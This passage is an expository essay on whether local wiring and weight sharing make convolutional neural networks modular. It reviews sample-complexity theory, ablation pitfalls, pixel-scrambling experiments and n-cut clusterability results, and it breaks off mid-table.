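# Does local wiring make convolutional networks modular inside?

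## What convolution fixes in advance, and what would count as a module

A convolutional neural network is an artificial neural network used mostly on images, for example to name the object in a photograph or read a handwritten digit. Two constraints on its wiring set it apart from a general-purpose network. Each unit takes input only from a small patch of the layer below, and the same weights apply to every patch. In *Convolutional Networks for Images, Speech, and Time-Series*, LeCun and Bengio list these two ideas with a third, subsampling, which only some of the networks use. They trace the local patches to the Perceptron, a learning machine of the early 1960s, and to Hubel and Wiesel's discovery, at almost the same time, of neurons in the cat's visual system that respond to one orientation in one small region.

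This wiring makes it true almost by construction that each unit in a trained network deals only with its own neighbourhood. It doesn't follow that the whole computation divides into separate pieces, or that a person could work out what each piece does.

### Counting the weights

A network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function (often one that replaces negative values with zero) to produce one number. The first layer's inputs are pixel values, and each later layer's inputs are the outputs of the layer before it. The designer chooses which connections exist, and training then adjusts the weights of those connections in small steps until the final outputs are close to the right answers on a set of labelled examples.

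In a dense layer, every unit connects to every input. Ghodsi notes in *Deep Learning* that m inputs and n outputs therefore need m × n weights, and that limiting each output to k connections reduces this to k × n. For example, a dense layer that turns a 32 by 32 greyscale image into another 32 by 32 map has 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs, so it needs 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 weights. If each output unit receives only the 3 by 3 patch around its own position, the count drops to 9 × 1,024 = 9,216, or slightly less, since patches at the image's border extend past its edge. This restriction is called local connectivity, and a layer that has it but keeps separate weights at every position is a locally connected layer. If all 1,024 outputs also use the same nine weights, which is called weight sharing, the layer is a convolution and the nine weights are its filter.

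The same steps look like this in the one-dimensional notation of *Towards Biologically Plausible Convolutional Networks* (2021), where $x_j$ is an input and $z_i$ an output:

$$z_i=\sum_{j} w_{ij}\,x_j$$

A dense layer leaves every $w_{ij}$ free. A locally connected layer sets $w_{ij}$ to zero unless $|i-j|\le k/2$, where $k$ is the width of the patch. A convolution also makes the weight depend only on the offset, so $w_{ij}$ becomes $w_{i-j}$.

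Locality removes more than 99% of the connections in the example, leaving 9,216. Weight sharing keeps all of these but stops their weights from varying independently. So if wiring can divide a network into parts, locality could do so directly, while weight sharing could matter only through its effect on what the network learns.

Neyshabur (2020) notes in *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch* that a dense network can compute anything its locally connected counterpart can, and that the locally connected network can compute anything the convolutional one can. Yet according to *Revisiting Spatial Invariance with Low-Rank Local Connectivity* (2020), convolution typically outperforms the locally connected layer on common image datasets, apparently because those datasets are too small to determine all of the locally connected layer's extra weights.

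The smaller class contributes an inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learning system prefer some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, describe it as the assumptions about the task that come with the architecture and the training algorithm. Small filters build in the assumption that the relevant features of an image are local. Weight sharing builds in the assumption that image statistics are roughly the same everywhere. A locally connected network doesn't share weights, so it has to learn that regularity from data, and in their setup it has as many weights as the convolutional network multiplied by the number of filter positions. Neither assumption is about modules, so any bias towards them would have to be a side effect.

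### Channels, where the wiring is dense after all

The count so far left out channels. One filter makes one kind of measurement, such as the strength of a vertical edge, at every position. A useful layer needs many kinds, so it has many filters, and each produces its own map of responses, called a channel. A colour photograph enters the network with three channels (red, green and blue), and a typical inner layer might have 64.

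A filter in the next layer covers a 3 by 3 patch of positions in *all* 64 of those channels. With $x_c(p)$ for the response of channel $c$ at position $p$, output channel $o$ is

$$y_o(p)=g\Big(b_o+\sum_{c=1}^{64}\;\sum_{\delta}W_{o,c}(\delta)\,x_c(p+\delta)\Big)$$

where $\delta$ runs over the nine offsets in the patch, $b_o$ is the constant and $g$ the nonlinear function. One filter therefore has 9 × 64 = 576 weights, and 64 of them have 36,864. There are 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of an input channel and an output channel, and each pair has its own nine weights.

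| Layer on a 32 by 32 map | 1 channel to 1 | 64 channels to 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1,048,576 | 4,294,967,296 |
| Locally connected, 3 by 3 | about 9,216 | about 37,748,736 |
| Convolution, 3 by 3 | 9 | 36,864 |

Each output unit receives input from 9 of the 1,024 positions and from all 64 channels. If we divide the image down the middle, only about 2% of the connections run between the halves, because only the units next to the dividing line receive input from the other side. If we instead divide the channels into any two sets of 32, half of the connections run between the sets, the same fraction as in a dense layer, because an ordinary convolution is densely connected across channels.

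Position 12 lies beside position 13, but channels have no neighbours, so channel 12 is no closer to channel 13 than to channel 50. If we reorder the 64 channels and reorder the matching weights in the next layer the same way, the network computes exactly what it did before. Training could still drive half of the weights to zero, leaving two separate streams of 32 channels. The wiring permits that outcome but does not obviously favour it, and the main question is whether it does so in some less obvious way.

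Some designs do restrict how channels mix. In *Modularity in Deep Learning*, Sun and Guyon (2023) describe depthwise separable convolution, which splits the operation into two steps. The depthwise step filters each channel separately (576 weights in the running example). The pointwise step then combines all the channels at each position (4,096 weights), so even this design keeps the channels separate for only one step.

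### How quickly positions mix

The separation between positions weakens with depth. A unit in the second layer receives a 3 by 3 patch of first-layer units, each of which received a 3 by 3 patch of pixels, so the second-layer unit depends on 5 by 5 pixels. The region of the input that can influence a unit is its receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width for a plain stack of $L$ layers:

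$$r_0 = 1+\sum_{l=1}^{L}(k_l-1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}s_i$$

Here $k_l$ is the filter width in layer $l$ and $s_l$ is the stride, the step from one patch to the next. Strides multiply, which is why pooling matters so much. Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutional Neural Networks* introduces pooling layers as a way to aggregate information across adjacent regions. A common version keeps only the largest response in each 2 by 2 block, which halves the map's height and width. Pooling works on each channel separately, so it merges positions but not channels.

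A small network for the 32 by 32 image could have two 3 by 3 convolutions, a 2 by 2 pooling, two more convolutions, another pooling and two final convolutions. By the formula, its receptive field after the sixth convolution is 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 4 + 4 + 2 + 8 + 8 = 32 pixels wide, the same as the image. Araujo, Norris and Sim list much larger receptive fields for well-known image classifiers: 195 pixels for AlexNet, 212 for VGG-16, 483 for the 50-layer ResNet and 3,039 for Inception-ResNet-v2. They note that the field usually covers the whole input in the most recent networks on their list.

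Pixels in a receptive field don't all count equally, so the field's size somewhat overstates the mixing. In a one-dimensional stack of two layers with filters of width three, the central pixel reaches the top unit by three paths and each outermost pixel by one. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the effective influence follows a bell curve and covers only a fraction of the theoretical field. Spatial separation therefore fades gradually through the network, and a unit can still depend mostly on nearby pixels many layers after its receptive field has grown to include distant ones.

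### Two meanings of "modular"

Sun and Guyon observe that researchers do not agree on a definition of modularity, even within deep learning. Their own minimal definition is that a thing is modular if it breaks down into parts. Any network meets that definition because it has layers, so judging the evidence requires a stricter one.

A stricter notion, structural modularity, considers only connections. Amer and Maul (2019), in *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks*, treat the network as a graph, with units as nodes and connections as edges. A module is a set of nodes with dense connections inside and sparse connections to the rest. One of several ways to score structural modularity is the normalized cut, which measures how much connection weight crosses between groups.

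Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, define functional modularity as the degree to which modules perform specialized and distinct functions. They list properties one might require of such a module: it carries out a sub-function of a larger task, it responds only to certain kinds of input, it has limited access to information elsewhere, and the other modules keep working if it is damaged.

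It would be convenient if the structural kind guaranteed the functional kind. An experiment by the same two researchers suggests otherwise. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built a network from two densely wired halves of 100 units and gave each half its own handwritten digit. The network had to report one of the two digits, and which one depended on whether both were odd or both even, or one of each. The halves therefore needed to exchange a single bit, and each could have specialized in its own digit. The experimenters varied the fraction $p$ of possible connections between the halves and scored the structure with $Q$, a standard measure that compares the connections inside groups with what random rewiring would give. In this design

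$$Q=\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

so complete separation gives 0.5. They measured specialization in three ways. Two of the measures began to rise only above $Q$ = 0.49, with fewer than 1% of the possible cross-connections in place, and the third rose substantially only from about 0.4. A network at 0.35, which looks decidedly modular on paper, could show almost no specialization.

These were small recurrent networks on an artificial task, so they settle nothing about convolution, but they do show that the inference from wiring to function can fail. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) note a similar problem in neuroscience, where a complete map of the neurons and connections of the worm *C. elegans* was not enough, by itself, to explain its behavior.

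Under both meanings, modularity can be spatial or channel-based. Spatial modularity is separation between units that process different regions of the image, while channel modularity is separation between groups of channels, whatever the region. A graph with one node for every unit at every position will show spatial modules in a convolutional network before any training, because most of the long connections do not exist. A graph with one node per channel, however, starts from all-to-all wiring. Two studies that use different graphs could therefore correctly reach opposite conclusions about the same network's modularity.

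Weight sharing complicates spatial modularity. The layer applies the same 64 filters at every position, so two distant regions handle different inputs but, border effects aside, do the same job. The channels are the place to look for a functional division of labour, at least up to the last layers, but the wiring doesn't impose one there.

### Why anyone would want modules

Interpretability research tries to explain a network's outputs from its inputs and internal structure. He and colleagues say that one of the field's difficulties is finding a suitable unit of analysis. Modules would be an attractive unit because a researcher could study them one at a time.

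A layer of 64 channels has 2,016 pairs that might interact, but only 224 would need examining if the layer consisted of eight independent groups of eight. Testing every combination of silenced channels would take 2<sup>64</sup> runs for the undivided layer and 8 × 256 = 2,048 for the divided one. Sun and Guyon note another benefit, which is that engineers can repair or update one module without disturbing the rest if different knowledge sits in different modules.

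Treating a group of channels as a module saves work only if the group is functionally independent. A group that looks separate in the weights does not qualify if its effects still depend on the rest of the network.

### Ablation and its traps

The usual test of independence is ablation, which means removing or silencing part of a trained network and seeing what performance is lost. In a convolutional network, the part is often a channel, which the experimenter silences by setting its map to zero at every position. Learned weight masks apply a similar idea at a finer grain by switching individual weights on or off.

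Suppose a researcher silences ten channels and the network gets worse at recognizing dogs. This alone is weak evidence that the channels specialize in dogs, because dogs may be a harder class that suffers first from any damage. The standard remedy is a test from neuropsychology called double dissociation, in which silencing group A impairs task 1 and spares task 2, while silencing group B does the reverse. Silencing random groups of the same size provides a comparison.

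Silencing a channel is an imperfect test of what it does. If two channels do the same work, silencing either one alone changes nothing, so both look useless. Zeroing a map can also give the next layer a pattern of input that it never received in training, and some of the damage may come from the unfamiliar input alone. Béna and Goodman, drawing on the literature on brain lesions, warn that single-lesion studies can mislead about causes, even when they show double dissociations.

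Researchers must also choose what to silence. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, separate three levels of modularity. The strictest requires different computations to occupy different units. The next requires them to occupy different directions after a rotation of the layer's activity, where each direction is a weighted mixture of many units. The loosest allows any well-behaved linear change of coordinates. They trained recurrent networks on eleven cognitive tasks and looked for a double dissociation between two tasks with no shared requirements. In softplus networks, groups of units gave a dissociation score of 0.59. In tanh networks, groups of units scored 0.00, while the rotation scored 0.37 and the looser linear map scored 0.47.

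They then looked for a similar split between content and style in image models, including two convolutional families, VGG and ConvNeXt. The loosest map consistently separated content from style best. The ResNet family was the main exception, with weak results for style under every kind of map. For the image models, they tested how well each part retrieved matching pictures but not what broke when they removed it, so this evidence for functional separation is weaker than the evidence from the recurrent networks. It still shows that mixed channels are little evidence against separable parts, because a network whose channels all take part in everything may have such parts along directions that don't line up with any single channel.

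### Three claims and what would sink them

The idea that local wiring makes a convolutional network modular inside comes in at least three strengths.

The weakest claim is that local wiring separates the processing of different image regions. Within a single layer, this is true by design. Over a whole network, it is a matter of degree, which one can test by changing the pixels in one corner and recording which units respond differently. If units assigned to the opposite corner changed about as much as those nearby, spatial separation would be lost by that depth. Given the receptive fields above, the separation must weaken towards the output, but how soon it does so is an open question.

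A stronger claim is that local wiring leads *training* to form specialized groups of channels. The wiring does not imply this, so the claim needs its own evidence, and two findings would count against it. The first would be that no grouping of the channels produces a double dissociation better than random groups of the same size do. Showing that single channels respond to many things would not be enough, since a group might specialize even if its members don't. Nor would Saha and colleagues' mixed directions support the claim, because they are not groups of channels. The second finding would be that specialized groups form just as readily in comparable dense networks. The modularity would then be real, but local wiring would not be its cause. The cause might instead be the data. One reason to suspect this is work cited by Sun and Guyon, which found that the features of two differently designed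 image networks, Inception and ResNet, were almost linear transformations of each other. A study of convolutional networks alone can't establish whether local wiring or something else causes the specialization, however careful its ablations are.

The strongest claim adds that people can understand the groups of channels. A group could pass every ablation test and still not meet this condition. For example, removing it might reliably ruin accuracy on 37 of a thousand image classes that have nothing in common that anyone can name. The group would be a module by any functional standard, but a researcher could study it separately and still be unable to explain it. Agreement on a label isn't sufficient either, because people readily find a theme in a handful of pictures. The label has to predict something, such as which new images the network will get wrong once the group is removed. If people's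 descriptions predicted that no better than chance, the claim would fail, even if the network's channels divided neatly.

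## What theory says local connectivity and weight sharing change

Theorists have mostly studied local connectivity and weight sharing to explain why convolutional networks need less data than dense ones. None of the results below is about modules, but if local wiring did push a network towards separable parts, the reason might appear in these proofs.

### Why the training algorithm has to enter

A dense network can compute anything its convolutional counterpart can, so any argument that the dense one needs more data has to depend on how the networks are trained. Training is hard to analyse in detail. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, avoided that analysis by using a symmetry argument, which only required them to show that training treats certain datasets alike.

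In the simplest example, an image has $d$ pixels. One pixel is +1 or −1, the rest are zero, and the label is the sign of the nonzero pixel. A dense network starts with weights drawn at random from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. It learns by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, which adjusts the weights using a few examples at a time.

1. Rotate every image by the same rotation $R$, so that $x$ becomes $Rx$. If $A$ is the matrix of first-layer weights, a second network with weights $AR^\top$ computes $AR^\top Rx = Ax$. It responds to the rotated images exactly as the first network responds to the originals.
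2. The two networks make the same errors, so the correction to the second network's weights equals the correction to the first's, multiplied by $R^\top$. One training step therefore preserves the relation between them, and so does every later step.
3. Gaussian weights have no preferred direction, which makes $AR^\top$ exactly as likely a starting point as $A$. Rotating the training and test images together therefore leaves the distribution of predictions unchanged. This property is orthogonal equivariance.
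4. Inner products fix a set of vectors up to rotation. For a given training set, then, the prediction on a new image can depend only on that image's inner products with the training images (all the images here have the same length).
5. Suppose there are fewer than $d/2$ training images. With probability at least one half, the new image lights a pixel that no training image lit. All its inner products are then zero, whether the pixel is +1 or −1, so the network can only guess. Its error rate is at least 1/4.

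Step 1 does not hold for a convolution, because rotating its weights generally produces something that is no longer a convolution. A one-pixel filter summed over all positions has a single weight, and only the sign of that weight matters, so one example is enough to learn it. A locally connected layer with one-pixel patches lacks this advantage because it has a separate weight for each pixel, and the weight for a pixel that has never lit up is still at its random starting value. The convolution's advantage in this example comes entirely from weight sharing.

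The main theorem of Li and colleagues is about $2d$-pixel images of Gaussian noise, labeled by which half has the larger sum of squares. For a fixed error rate, any orthogonally equivariant method needs on the order of $d^2$ examples, while a two-layer convolutional network needs a number that doesn't grow with $d$. The requirement is quadratic because an equivariant learner does equally well on every rotated version of the task, so its examples must contain enough information to tell the versions apart. A rotation in $d$ dimensions has $d(d-1)/2$ free angles, and each label supplies at most one bit.

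They also proved a version with explicit constants, in which the target is a weighted sum of the squares of $d$ pixels, with unknown weights. To keep the squared error within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels' mean square, the dense network needs at least $\frac{d(d+3)}{2}(1-\varepsilon)-1$ examples, while the convolutional one needs at most $d$. With 1,024 pixels and $\varepsilon$ = 0.1, that is at least about 473,000 examples for the dense network and at most 1,024 for the convolutional one.

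Some of this gap depends on the optimizer. Adam and AdaGrad, two popular alternatives to SGD, treat all orderings of the pixels alike, but not all rotations. For them, the proven gap is only of order $d$. This was proven for the task of telling two adjacent lit pixels from two lit pixels with a dark one between them. Reordering pixels that were never lit in training turns one kind of image into the other and leaves every training image unchanged. With 1,024 pixels, a dense network needs at least 103 examples to reduce its expected error to 1/4, while nine are enough for the best-fitting convolutional network to be perfect with 99% probability.

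### A price for each constraint

These theorems compare convolutional networks with dense ones and leave out the locally connected case. *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks* (Lahoti, Karp and colleagues, 2024) compares all three on a task a little more like finding a cat in a photograph. Each image consists of $k$ separate patches of $d$ numbers each. One patch, chosen at random, contains a fixed pattern or its negative, and Gaussian noise covers the whole image. The network must output the pattern's sign. All three networks have a single hidden layer of $k$ units, and the patches in the wiring match the patches in the task.

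| Network | Order of examples needed | With $k$ = 64, $d$ = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | at least $k^2d$ | 65,536 |
| Locally connected | at least $kd$, at most $k(k+d)$ | 1,024 to 5,120 |
| Convolutional | at most $k+d$ | 80 |

All the bounds also grow with the noise variance, and they leave out constants and some logarithmic factors, so the last column gives only rough ratios. Lahoti and colleagues attribute the ratios to two factors of $k$ in the dense network's bound, one from finding where the patches are and one from learning the pattern separately in each patch. Local wiring removes the first factor, and weight sharing removes the second because a single filter learns from every patch.

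Under these bounds, each constraint has the same guaranteed saving, a factor of $kd/(k+d)$, or 12.8 in the example. This factor is never larger than the smaller of $k$ and $d$, so with patches of one or two pixels the theorem would guarantee almost no saving from locality, however large the image.

Mori and Weber analyze how training proceeds. In their model, a convolutional teacher network supplies the labels and a student network learns to reproduce them. The input has $P$ positions with $D$ numbers at each, and the equations are exact as $D$ becomes very large. When the positions are statistically independent, a locally connected student follows the same learning curve as a convolutional one, but exactly $P$ times more slowly. This is because each example corrects a shared filter once for every position, while a separate filter is corrected only from its own position.

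To isolate locality, they varied the width of the student's filter. A student with the teacher's filter width needed a number of examples proportional to $D$, while a student with a wider filter needed $D \log D$. They found this by solving their equations numerically and did not prove it. The effect is much smaller than the factor of $k$ above, but the comparison is also different, because here even the student with the wider filter shares its weights.

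In natural images the positions are correlated, and here the case for weight sharing gets weaker. With noisy labels and the same small fixed learning rate, both students keep some error however long they train. The locally connected student's error does not depend on the correlation, while the convolutional student's grows with it. To leading order, Mori and Weber's formulas give the ratio

$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{conv}}}{\varepsilon_{\text{local}}}=1+(P-1)\,c\,\sqrt{\frac{1+2T}{(1+T)^2-T^2c^2}}$$

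where $T$ is the mean square of the teacher's weights and $c$ the correlation between positions. A flaw in a shared filter produces related mistakes everywhere, and these add up. Mistakes from separate filters partly cancel. For $P$ = 6, $c$ = 0.5 and $T$ = 1, the convolutional student's remaining error is about 3.2 times the other's. This isn't the last word, because tuning the learning rate separately for each student puts the convolutional one ahead again in long training runs. The model also gives every pair of positions the same correlation, whereas in a photograph correlation falls with distance.

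### Functions with hierarchical local structure

Another group of results starts from the function to be learned. Take a function $f$ of eight variables that combines them in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on:

$$u_i=\phi_{1i}(x_{2i-1},x_{2i})\ \text{ for } i=1,\dots,4$$

$$v_1=\phi_{21}(u_1,u_2),\qquad v_2=\phi_{22}(u_3,u_4),\qquad f=\phi_3(v_1,v_2)$$

Each constituent function has two inputs. A plain table of $f$ with ten levels per variable would need $10^8$ entries, while separate tables for the seven constituent functions would need 700 in total.

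*Hierarchically Compositional Tasks and Deep Convolutional Networks* (Deza, Liao and colleagues, 2020) summarizes theorems by Poggio and others on how many weights a neural network needs to reach a given accuracy. For continuous functions in general, the number can grow exponentially with the number of variables, whether the network is shallow or deep. For a hierarchy of local functions, a deep network wired in the same pattern needs a number that grows only linearly. This exponential saving comes from locality at each level. Weight sharing also reduces the number, but not exponentially.

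These theorems are about what a network can represent, and a function can be easy to represent but hard to learn. There is some evidence that locality also matters more for learning. Mori and Weber cite work by Favero and others (2021) on kernel regression, a method that is easier to analyse than network training. In that work, locality determined the exponent of the learning curve (how fast the error falls as data grows), and translation invariance did not. This result is in tension with the equal savings in the patch task, so which constraint matters more probably depends on the task. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) still describes the theory of why convolutional networks outperform dense ones as incomplete.

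### Scrambling the pixels

The theorems do not establish which real tasks have this hierarchical structure. To find out, Deza and colleagues rearranged the pixels of every training and test image in the same way. This scrambling loses no information, but it separates pixels that were neighbours. They varied its severity, starting either from large blocks or from fine detail. Using CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes, they compared VGG11, a deep convolutional network, with several dense networks, two of which had as many weights as VGG11.

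On object recognition, VGG11 clearly beat the dense networks on intact images. Its lead shrank as scrambling increased, and with full scrambling its lead over dense networks of equal size disappeared. The dense networks did equally well at every level of scrambling, as expected from the symmetry argument, because a fixed scramble only reorders the pixels. A convolutional network with about 6,000 weights roughly matched the far larger dense networks on intact images, so more weights do not explain VGG11's lead.

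Scrambling hardly affected performance on other tasks. To test texture, the experimenters replaced each photograph with a synthetic texture and kept its class label. The convolutional networks did slightly better than the dense ones, and scrambling made little difference to any of them, which is strange if texture is a local pattern. The textures began as noise coloured to match the original photograph, and scrambling preserves colours, so the networks may have relied on colour. If they did, the experiment provides little evidence about texture.

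The third task was to estimate an image's average colour, which a single layer with equal weights computes exactly. A shallow dense network had a lower error than VGG11, and scrambling lowered VGG11's error towards the dense network's. So local wiring can be the wrong bias when the answer doesn't depend on where anything is.

### Can a dense network find the wiring itself?

Plain SGD doesn't seem to produce local wiring in a dense network, even though local wiring helps this much with photographs. In a preliminary experiment, Deza and colleagues wrote out a convolutional network's starting weights as a dense matrix and added about 4,100 long-range weights to the 72,900 in the first layer. If SGD favoured locality, the extra weights should have shrunk during training, but their overall size kept growing.

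In *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, Neyshabur first measured what there was to gain. He built a shallow network with one convolution and a deep one with eight, each followed by two dense layers, and then removed the constraints one at a time. After 4,000 passes through CIFAR-10, the test accuracies were:

| | Convolutional | Locally connected | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 87.05% | 85.86% | 78.63% |
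| Deep | 89.79% | 86.07% | 63.62% |

Removing weight sharing lowered accuracy by 1.2 points in the shallow network and 3.7 in the deep one. Also removing locality lowered it by another 7.2 and 22.5 points, respectively. On a dataset of photographed house numbers, the shallow locally connected network slightly outperformed the convolutional one, with 93.98% accuracy against 93.38%.

Neyshabur then tried to recover locality with a training method he calls β-LASSO. It adds a penalty proportional to the absolute size of each weight, and after every step it sets weights below a threshold to zero. In the shallow dense network, it raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 78.63% to 85.19%, within a point of the network he wired locally by hand. The first-layer filters became local and used only some of the pixels in their neighbourhoods, apparently because adjacent pixels carry nearly the same information.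 Under plain SGD the filters had stayed dense, though nearby pixels got similar weights.

β-LASSO has no information about which pixels are adjacent, and scrambling them all in the same way would not change its accuracy. The locality must have come from the statistics of the images, once the penalty made connections costly. Later work narrows down which statistics matter. Mori and Weber cite a finding by Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) that local filters can emerge in dense networks because the inputs are *not* Gaussian. Pairwise correlations describe Gaussian inputs completely, up to their averages, so the cause has to include something more, such as the sharp edges in real images. The proofs above that use Gaussian inputs could not have revealed this effect.

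Neyshabur left learning weight sharing to future work. His bound on the gap between training and test error includes the length of a description of which weights are equal. For an arbitrary pattern of equal weights, that description can be long enough to cancel the benefit of sharing, so pushing weights to be equal isn't enough, and the pattern also has to be simple, as it is in a convolution.

### From sample counts to modules

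The sample-complexity results can't support a claim about groups of channels, because the convolutional networks that Li and colleagues, Lahoti and colleagues, and Mori and Weber analyse have only one filter each, and so only one channel.

Extending the theorems to multiple channels would not be enough either. A network whose channels have split into two separate streams is just as local, and shares its weights just as much, as one whose channels all mix, so those two properties alone give no reason to expect one over the other. Any preference has to come from the task or from how training works.

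The usual random starting weights come from the same distribution for every channel in a layer, so training treats all relabellings of the channels alike and can't favour any particular grouping, such as channels 1 to 32 against 33 to 64. Training could still produce groups despite this symmetry. In Mori and Weber's model, the student network with too wide a filter first gets stuck in a state that is its own mirror image. Small accidental differences in its starting weights then grow exponentially until it settles on one of several equally good solutions. Channels could separate into groups in a similar way, with different members in each training run, but no proof so far shows that they do.

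Hierarchical locality comes closer to modularity, but only of the spatial kind. In a network wired like the eight-variable function, the part that computes $\phi_{11}$ receives only $x_1$ and $x_2$, and it stays separate from its neighbours until the branches join. The patches of a real convolutional network usually overlap, which makes even this separation less clear. Each branch point also corresponds to *all* the channels at one position, and the theorems don't restrict how computation is divided among those channels. Similarly, the β-LASSO result shows that a penalty on connections can produce local wiring between pixels, but experiments are needed to determine whether such a penalty also separates channels.

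Weight sharing does guarantee one thing that people often want from modules, which is reuse. *Sample complexity bounds for categorical Markov random fields via Discrete Diffusions* (2026) has a minimal example, a layer that computes

$$y_j=\rho(a\,x_j+b\,x_{j+1})$$

with $\rho$ a nonlinear function. At three positions its weights are $(a,b,a,b,a,b)$, so two free numbers have six uses. The filter works like a subroutine that a programmer writes once and calls from many places. If the input pattern moves one position along, the response moves with it. A dense network would have to learn this reuse from data, and it may fail to.

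Weight sharing is a limited form of module reuse, because a filter performs the same operation at each position rather than serving several different tasks. In a layer with 64 channels and 1,024 positions, the unit that repeats across positions is the whole bank of 64 filters, including its connections to every channel in the layer below. A researcher who works out what the bank does at one position can apply the explanation to the other 1,023, apart from effects at the border, but still has to explain 64 interconnected channels.

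## Evidence from connection weights and activity, without intervention

Training could still have sorted those 64 channels into groups that interact little with one another. The easiest way to find out is to examine the weights of a trained network without silencing any part of it. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) did this for dense and convolutional image classifiers in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*.

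### Scoring a division of a network

They treat a dense network as a graph of units and connections, and give each edge the absolute value of the connection's weight, so signs disappear. The degree of a node is the total weight of its edges. For a group of nodes $X$, the volume $\mathrm{vol}(X)$ is the sum of its members' degrees, and $W(X,\bar X)$ is the total weight of the edges that lead out of the group. A division into $k$ groups then has the normalized cut, or n-cut,

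$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}$$

Suppose a layer has eight inputs in a row and eight outputs in a row, and each output connects to the input at its own position and to that input's immediate neighbours. All weights are 1. The two outputs at the ends have only two inputs each, so there are 22 edges. A cut down the middle puts inputs and outputs 1 to 4 on one side and 5 to 8 on the other. Only two edges cross it, one from input 5 to output 4 and one from input 4 to output 5. The 22 edges have 44 ends, split equally between the two mirror-image halves, so each half has volume 22. The n-cut is 2/22 + 2/22, or about 0.18.

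In the dense version, all 64 possible edges exist and 32 of them cross. Each half has volume 64, so the n-cut is 32/64 + 32/64 = 1.0.

The n-cut divided by $k$ is easier to interpret, because it is the chance that a randomly picked edge leads out of its group. To pick the edge, we choose a group at random, then choose one of its edge ends with probability proportional to the edge's weight. The chance that the edge leads out is 9% for the local wiring and 50% for the dense wiring.

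Most of the published results use twelve groups. If every unit connected equally to every unit in the next layer, and each group contained a twelfth of each layer, then 11/12 of each group's edge weight would go to other groups and the n-cut would be 11. Scores around 10 or 11 therefore mean that the network is barely divided into groups at all.

### The convolutional graph has no positions

For convolutional networks, Filan and colleagues build a different graph. Each *channel* becomes one node, and the edge between input channel $c$ and output channel $o$ has the weight

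$$A_{co}=\sum_{\delta}\left|W_{o,c}(\delta)\right|$$

which adds up the absolute weights of one slice of the filter, nine of them if the filter is 3 by 3. Where the network rescales a channel between layers (batch normalization), the edge weight includes the rescaling. The graph leaves out the input layer and any dense layers at the end.

In this graph, the row of eight positions shrinks to two nodes joined by one edge of weight 3, so there is nothing left to divide. A slice with nine weights of 1 produces the same edge as a slice with a single weight of 9 in the centre, and a filter as wide as the whole image could produce it too. The published method tests only channel modularity, so it can't detect the 0.18 in the example, which came entirely from local connectivity.

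That makes it suitable for studying whether training forms groups of channels, but it also makes comparisons with dense networks uneven. The dense graph contains a node for every pixel, so a dense network's score can fall when units are grouped with the part of the image they use. The same kind of separation does not lower a convolutional network's score.

### Finding the groups and ruling out luck

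Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is computationally intractable for a graph of this size, so Filan and colleagues use spectral clustering, which approximates it:

1. Put the edge weights in a matrix $A$ and the degrees on the diagonal of a matrix $D$, and compute the normalized Laplacian $D^{-1}(D-A)$.
2. Find the $k$ eigenvectors of this matrix with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector gives every node a number, and nodes that share heavy edges tend to get similar numbers. If the graph consisted of $k$ disconnected pieces, the numbers would be constant within each piece.
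3. Use each node's $k$ numbers as its coordinates, and group nodes that lie close together with a standard algorithm called k-means.

A low n-cut alone is weak evidence of modularity, because any uneven set of weights can be divided somewhat better than a uniform one. So the researchers made 50 copies of each trained network, shuffled the weights within each layer of the copies, and clustered the copies too. For convolutional networks, they shuffled the edges between pairs of channels, which keeps each filter slice intact but changes which channels it connects. A network has high relative clusterability if its n-cut is well below those of its shuffled copies. If its n-cut is below all 50, the result is significant at about the 2% level.

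The shuffles also control for groups that consist of layers. In a deep network, a group can keep much of its edge weight inside by containing several neighbouring layers, even without parallel streams. This seems to have happened when Filan and colleagues divided pruned dense networks into only two groups. The n-cuts were between 0.31 and 0.33, while a division of a uniform network into two parallel halves would score about 1. If all the surviving weights were the same size, a cut between the first and second hidden layers would score 0.34, so the algorithm probably separated early layers from late ones. Shuffling weights within a layer doesn't change the score of such a cut, which would explain why none of those 40 networks had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffled copies, whereas nearly all of them did with four, seven or ten groups.

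### Dense networks divide more than convolutional ones

The dense networks had four hidden layers of 256 units. Filan and colleagues trained them on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on Fashion-MNIST, which has clothing pictures in the same format. Some of the training runs used dropout, which turns off randomly chosen units during training. They measured each network twice, before and after a final phase of pruning, in which training continues while 90% of the weights are gradually set to zero. They included pruning because pressure to save connections may be one cause of modularity in biology.

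They then repeated the experiments with a small convolutional network of three 64-channel layers and with a version of VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10. Each row of the table covers five training runs.

| Network and data | Training | N-cut | Mean n-cut of shuffled copies | Runs below all 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, MNIST | plain | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 |
| | dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 |
| | pruning | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 |
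| | dropout and pruning | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | plain | 10.69 | 10.67 | 0 |
| | dropout | 10.69 | 10.70 | 0 |
| | pruning | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 |
| | dropout and pruning | 10.27 | 10.07 | 0 |
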